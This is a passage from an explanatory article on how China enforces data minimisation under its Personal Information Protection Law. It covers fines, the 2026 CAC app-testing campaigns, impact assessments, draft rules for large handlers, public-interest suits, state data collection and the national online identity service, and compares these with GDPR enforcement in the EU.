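| Maximum fine for the company | 1 million yuan, if it refuses to correct the fault | 50 million yuan or 5% of annual revenue |
| Fine for the people responsible | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | 100,000 to 1 million yuan, with a possible ban from senior posts |

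The article doesn't define "grave" or specify which of the two upper limits applies. If the restaurant app had annual revenue of 2 billion yuan, 5% would be 100 million yuan, twice the fixed limit. The 8-billion-yuan fine on Didi suggests that the CAC is willing to use the percentage limit against a large company.

For ordinary violations, Article 66 provides for a fine only if the company refuses to make corrections. A company that collects too much data can therefore wait until a regulator objects and then stop, so it has little financial reason to minimise beforehand. Regulators do sometimes fine a company immediately, as they did the Chongqing property company that used customers' faces for marketing.

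The larger recent fines mostly concern data exports. In June 2026 the Shanghai branch of the CAC fined an online travel platform 10 million yuan (about $1.47 million) for sending personal information abroad in breach of the terms of its approval, according to Luo. A smaller Shanghai case is more relevant to data minimisation. The CAC approved a hotel management company's request to transfer reservation data but rejected certain data fields as unnecessary. The company sent them anyway, and the regulator fined it.

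In that case, the regulator had reviewed the data field by field before the transfer, so nobody had to argue later about what "necessary" meant. The PIPL has no similar review for data that stays in China, so the CAC does not approve the restaurant app's use of three years of orders before the app starts ranking with them.

### The 2026 campaigns

On 2 April 2026 the CAC and the two ministries announced seven linked campaigns. They cover apps and SDKs, internet advertising, education, transport, healthcare, finance, and crimes involving personal information. Sabio's translation of the announcement shows that many of the targeted faults concern excessive collection:

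- car parks that make drivers register and give a phone number before they can pay by scanning a code
- schools and training companies that collect parents' occupations
- banks and lending platforms that read contacts, text messages and call histories in the name of risk control
- hospitals, schools and banks that accept only facial recognition as proof of identity when another method would work.

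China Briefing (2026) describes the campaigns as a stage in making enforcement routine rather than a sudden crackdown, and says regulators now test whether companies apply minimisation in their products as well as in their policies. It also warns that an app's operator remains responsible for the SDKs inside it, so the restaurant app's operator would still be responsible if its map SDK read a user's position too often.

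The CAC published interim results on 19 August, which appear in 新华网's *2026年个人信息保护系列专项行动取得阶段性成效* (2026). The percentages below are calculated from its rounded figures:

| Result | Apps and SDKs | Share of those reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed | Over 20,000 | |
| Told to fix faults | Over 4,000 | About 20% |
| Publicly named | Over 1,100 | About 5.5% |
| Removed from app stores or penalised in other ways | Over 400 | About 2% |

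Regulators also screened more than 90,000 companies and institutions in education, transport, healthcare and finance, and had them fix over 12,000 problems. According to Xinhua, regulators named just over 1,100 apps and SDKs in all of 2025. The 2026 campaign had matched that total by August.

These numbers show that regulators are active and that app operators face a real risk of being tested. They don't show that a fifth of Chinese apps break the law, because regulators choose which apps to examine and probably look for likely offenders. They also don't show how much less data apps now collect. The totals combine excessive collection with other faults, such as a missing complaints address.

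Some corrections may not reduce data collection. Suppose the restaurant app reads the phone model but its privacy policy omits this. The operator can fix the policy by adding "phone model" to the list of data collected, while the app continues to collect as much as before.

### Which faults the notices name

Notices about individual apps give a better idea of what testers find. 内蒙古新闻网's *40款App被通报！均存在违法违规收集个人信息问题* (2026) reproduces one from 3 December, based on tests by a Ministry of Public Security laboratory between 28 September and 8 November. It names 40 apps, some of them for several faults:

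| Fault | Apps |
|---|---|
| Collecting or using information without consent | 27 |
| Publishing no rules on collection | 10 |
| Not listing what third parties receive, or who they are | 7 |
| Not explaining the purpose when asking for a permission or sensitive information | 5 |
| Collecting or using more than necessary, such as location or contacts in an unrelated situation | 3 |
| No proper channel for complaints | 2 |
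| Forcing users to consent to unnecessary collection | 1 |
| No working way to delete an account | 1 |
| No convenient way to correct or delete information or refuse its use | 1 |

Only four of the 40 apps appear under the two headings about unnecessary data. One is a bus-charter platform, which had also published no rules on data collection. Another is a fund company's mini-program that forced users to consent to unnecessary collection.

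The share was similar in the CAC's September notice on 30 apps, which 求是网 reproduces, but the most common fault was having no working way to delete an account, found in eleven apps compared with one of the 40 in December. The difference probably reflects what each group of testers chose to check at least as much as any change in how apps behave.

Missing privacy notices and missing consent are easy to prove. A tester can open an app without tapping "agree" and record whether it sends data. To prove that an app collects too much, the tester must also decide what it needs. This is fairly simple for a calculator that reads contacts, but much harder for a ranking system that uses old orders. Neither notice has a heading for keeping data too long or using too much of it to personalise.

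Publicly naming apps seems to get visible faults fixed. When the police laboratory retested the 35 apps from its previous notice, only five still had problems, and app stores removed them.

### Making companies justify their data in advance

Because a test on a phone shows so little of what happens on a server, the PIPL also makes handlers examine themselves. Article 55 requires an impact assessment for sensitive information and automated decisions, and also before a handler:

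- entrusts information to a contractor, gives it to another handler or makes it public
- sends information abroad
- does anything else that has a major influence on individuals.

The restaurant app needs an assessment for its ranking and another for its use of a cloud contractor, although it could cover both in one document. Article 56 requires the assessment to cover the necessity of the purpose and method, the effect on people, the security risks and the protective measures.

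If the operator wants to extend the order history used for ranking from three months to three years, its assessment should record why it wants the older orders and what they add. In the earlier example, they raised the share of customers who found their chosen restaurant in the top five from 62% to 62.5%. The assessment should also consider that three years of meals can reveal an illness or a religion. An inspector could then ask whether half a percentage point justifies that risk, which would be hard to do without the document.

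Article 54 requires regular audits, which check what happened after a system went into use. A handler might promise in its assessment to remove orders from the ranking after three months, and an audit could find that the deletion program had failed. Under Article 64, a regulator can require the handler to hire a specialised institution to do the audit if the regulator sees a fairly large risk or if a security incident occurs.

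A weakness of these duties is that the company assesses its own plans. The PIPL doesn't require it to publish the assessment or send it to a regulator, so a badly reasoned one may go unread outside the company for years.

The GDPR requires an impact assessment only if processing is likely to create a high risk, so the PIPL's duty covers more of ordinary personalisation. But under Article 36 of the GDPR, a company must consult its data protection authority before processing begins if a high risk would remain despite its precautions. The PIPL has no such step, and checks on its assessments depend more on later inspections.

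### Lighter rules for small handlers, heavier ones for the largest

The simplified rules for handlers with fewer than 100,000 people's information come with an audit checklist and an impact assessment form that a small company can fill in itself, according to the official announcement. A handler with a personal information protection certificate can skip audits while the certificate is valid. The rules also set out when regulators should reduce a penalty or impose none.

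CMS (2026) stresses that the rules simplify compliance for small handlers and are not intended to lower protection. A noodle chain with 40,000 members may use a shorter form, but Article 6 still bars it from collecting birthdays it doesn't need. The simplification makes sense for such a business, which would otherwise pay lawyers to document a simple loyalty card.

The number of people is still a crude measure of risk. A leak from a fertility clinic with 20,000 patients could do far more harm than one from a weather app with 200,000 users. The stricter rules on sensitive information continue to apply to the clinic, but regulators should also be slower to reduce its penalties.

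The CAC's draft of August 2026 would instead tighten the rules for the largest handlers. According to Reed Smith's *China proposes enhanced data protection rules for large-scale personal information handlers* (2026), a handler would have to meet three conditions. It must hold the information of at least ten million people, it must provide important online services or run several kinds of business that use personal information, and its processing must significantly affect national security, the economy, social stability or public health. Companies would apply for designation, and the regulators would publish a list. The restaurant app, with one million users, would fall between the two regimes.

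Under the draft, a designated company would have to list, for each function, the data it uses, the permissions it calls on and how often. It would have to protect combined data as sensitive if the combination met the test in Article 28 of the PIPL. When a user turned off personalised recommendations, the company would have to stop using the relevant information for that purpose.

The last clause is narrower than the April announcement, which also criticised companies for continuing to *collect* information after users turned off personalised advertising. As in the PIPL, the limit on further logging would have to come from separate clauses on necessity and deletion. A clear ban on collection in the same clause would settle whether logging must stop.

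The draft would also strengthen supervision inside the company. The officer in charge of personal information could report to the provincial CAC office if managers ignored a warning without good reason. An outsider would chair an oversight committee, and outsiders would hold at least two thirds of its seats. Caixin Global's *China proposes independent privacy oversight committees for big tech* (2026) describes the draft as a step in applying the PIPL's "gatekeeper" provision, Article 58, which already requires large platforms to have an independent body made up mainly of outsiders.

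Such a committee could be more useful for data minimisation than another round of app tests if it had access to internal experiments and members with technical knowledge who were willing to press the company. It could then ask how much worse the ranking became with half the data. Under the draft, regulators could also order a company to dissolve a committee that failed to do its job.

### Claims by users and prosecutors

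Under Article 69, a handler that infringes someone's personal information rights and causes harm must pay compensation unless it can prove that it was not at fault. The court bases the amount on the person's loss or the handler's gain, or on the circumstances if it can't determine either.

Even with the presumption of fault, a user must prove what happened. If a customer turns off personalised ranking and suspects that the restaurant app still logs what she views, she has to show that the logging continued. Only then would the operator need to show that it had taken proper care, for example by testing the switch.

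Her best approach may be to request a copy of her information under Article 45. If the copy includes a list of dessert shops she viewed after turning off the ranking, she has her evidence. She can sue under Article 50 if the operator refuses the request, but she may never know if the copy it supplies is incomplete.

Users rarely stand to recover enough money to justify suing. Luo, whom the English-learning company forced to answer profiling questions, received the full amount he had asked for, which was only 2,900 yuan. If an app's excessive logging did 5 yuan of harm to each of a million customers, the total would be 5 million yuan, but each customer would be unlikely to sue over 5 yuan.

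Article 70 addresses this problem by allowing suits from prosecutors' offices, consumer organisations specified by law, and organisations designated by the CAC when a handler infringes the rights of many people. Shortly before the PIPL, prosecutors in Hangzhou's Yuhang district brought a similar suit against a short-video company that had collected children's information without proper parental consent and recommended videos of children to users who had shown an interest in such videos. The company settled in 2021, agreeing to change its app and pay 1.5 million yuan for child protection.

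Public-interest suits could also test how much data a personalised feature needs, because a prosecutor can afford technical experts and a court can require the company to explain itself. Their main limit is who may sue. An independent privacy group like noyb would need to be on the CAC's list before it could bring such a case in China. The GDPR lets qualifying non-profit bodies represent people who ask them to, and EU countries may let such bodies act without a request. The two laws are closer on individual claims, since the GDPR also makes a company that breached the law prove it wasn't responsible for the damage.

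### The state as a collector of data

The main criticism of Chinese enforcement is that it restrains companies more than the state. Articles 33 to 37 of the PIPL cover state bodies, which must follow the law and may not process more personal information than their statutory duties require, so data minimisation applies to them too. But they don't need consent to perform those duties, and Article 35 lets them withhold notice if giving it would impede their work. Without notice, people may not know that an agency holds data on their movements, so they can't easily complain that it holds too much.

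The consequences of a breach also differ. Under Article 68, a superior body or a regulator orders the state body to correct the fault, and the officials responsible face disciplinary sanctions. The article has no equivalent of the 5% fine. This is partly reasonable, since taxpayers would pay a fine imposed on a hospital or a city government, but it makes enforcement depend heavily on whether one part of the state is willing to discipline another.

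The regulator is also barely separate from the government. The CAC and the office of the Communist Party's Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission are one organisation with two names, and the April announcement used the Party name. NPC Observer, a website that tracks Chinese legislation, lists that office among the PIPL's principal drafters. The same organisation also issues detailed rules, investigates companies and supervises online speech.

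The CAC depends on the Party but is still willing to penalise businesses, as its fine against Didi shows. State-run services are tested too. The December notice names 铁路95306, the national railway's freight app, and health apps with Nanjing, Yiwu and Gansu province in their names. The criticism that the CAC lacks independence is much stronger for police and security agencies, because none of the 2026 campaigns lists them as a target and no outside authority examines what they collect.

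Some legal duties also require operators to keep more data. The Cybersecurity Law makes them keep network logs for at least six months, and the August draft would set a similar minimum for records of staff access to personal information. Access records can protect users by helping investigators find an employee who sold addresses. But the operator must secure these records too, and investigators can also use network logs to trace users.

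Identity checks raise the same problem on a larger scale. Chinese law requires people to verify their identity before using services such as phone lines, messaging and online posting. Each company that performs the check may then hold the user's name, ID number and perhaps a photograph of their face.

The government's answer is a national online identity service, which has had its own rules since July 2025. It works in three steps:

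1. A person registers once with an official app, using an identity document.
2. The service gives her an online number and certificate that do not display her name or ID number.
3. When another app has to check her identity, she uses the certificate, and the app receives confirmation without needing a copy of her document.

Officials present the identity-check service as data minimisation. Article 62 of the PIPL promotes such services, and in August 2026 the regulators included wider use of this service in their plans for protecting personal information, according to 新华网. Use is voluntary, and the August draft would let large companies adopt it but not require them to. By the end of 2025, people had downloaded the app more than 60 million times and used it for 170 million identity checks, fewer than three per download.

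Critics reply that the service moves the data instead of reducing it. When the government published a draft in 2024, Chinese legal scholars including Lao Dongyan of Tsinghua University warned that a central system could make it easier to monitor what people do online. A single service could record which apps each person signs in to. The scheme is voluntary, but it could become hard to avoid if enough companies adopted it. If the law required fewer identity checks, neither companies nor the state would need the information.

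Which side is right depends on the service. If a messaging company must verify its users anyway, a certificate is better than another copy of their ID cards, because thieves can't steal documents that the company doesn't hold. The restaurant app needs only a name, an address and a phone number to deliver a meal, so an official identity check would give the state more information without giving the operator anything useful. The certificate doesn't limit what either company learns from a user's behaviour, which is the information that personalisation mostly relies on.

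### Slower and more independent enforcement in the EU

Article 52 of the GDPR requires each data protection authority to act with complete independence, including from its own government. The EU also treats the state differently from companies in some ways. Each country may decide whether its authority can fine public bodies, and a separate directive covers the police, but an outside authority still supervises both public bodies and the police.

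The GDPR's maximum fine for breaches of basic principles such as data minimisation is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. The largest penalties are about the same size in both systems. Ireland's authority fined Meta €1.2 billion in 2023 over data transfers to the United States, while Didi's fine was about $1.2 billion. Below that level, EU fines seem to be much heavier than China's. In August 2026 the journal that published Luo's article reported that Finland's authority had fined the ride-hailing company Yango €100 million, more than 60 times the penalty on the travel platform in Shanghai.

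The EU's main weakness is delay. In cross-border cases, the authority in the country where a company has its main EU base normally leads the investigation, and other authorities can object to its draft decision. The privacy group noyb complained about Facebook's and Instagram's personalised advertising on 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR began to apply. In its draft decisions, the Irish authority accepted that Meta could rely on its contract with users to justify this advertising. Other authorities objected, and the European Data Protection Board overruled the Irish authority on this point. The Irish authority announced fines totalling €390 million in January 2023, more than four and a half years after the complaints.

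The CAC's September notice, with its deadline of 15 working days, suits faults like a missing privacy policy or a broken delete button, but it contains almost no reasoning that another company could apply to a ranking system. EU decisions usually explain why the company did or didn't need the data, and companies can challenge that reasoning in court.

A regulation that the EU adopted in 2025 should reduce the delays by limiting most cross-border investigations to 15 months, with extensions for complex ones. It applies from April 2027.
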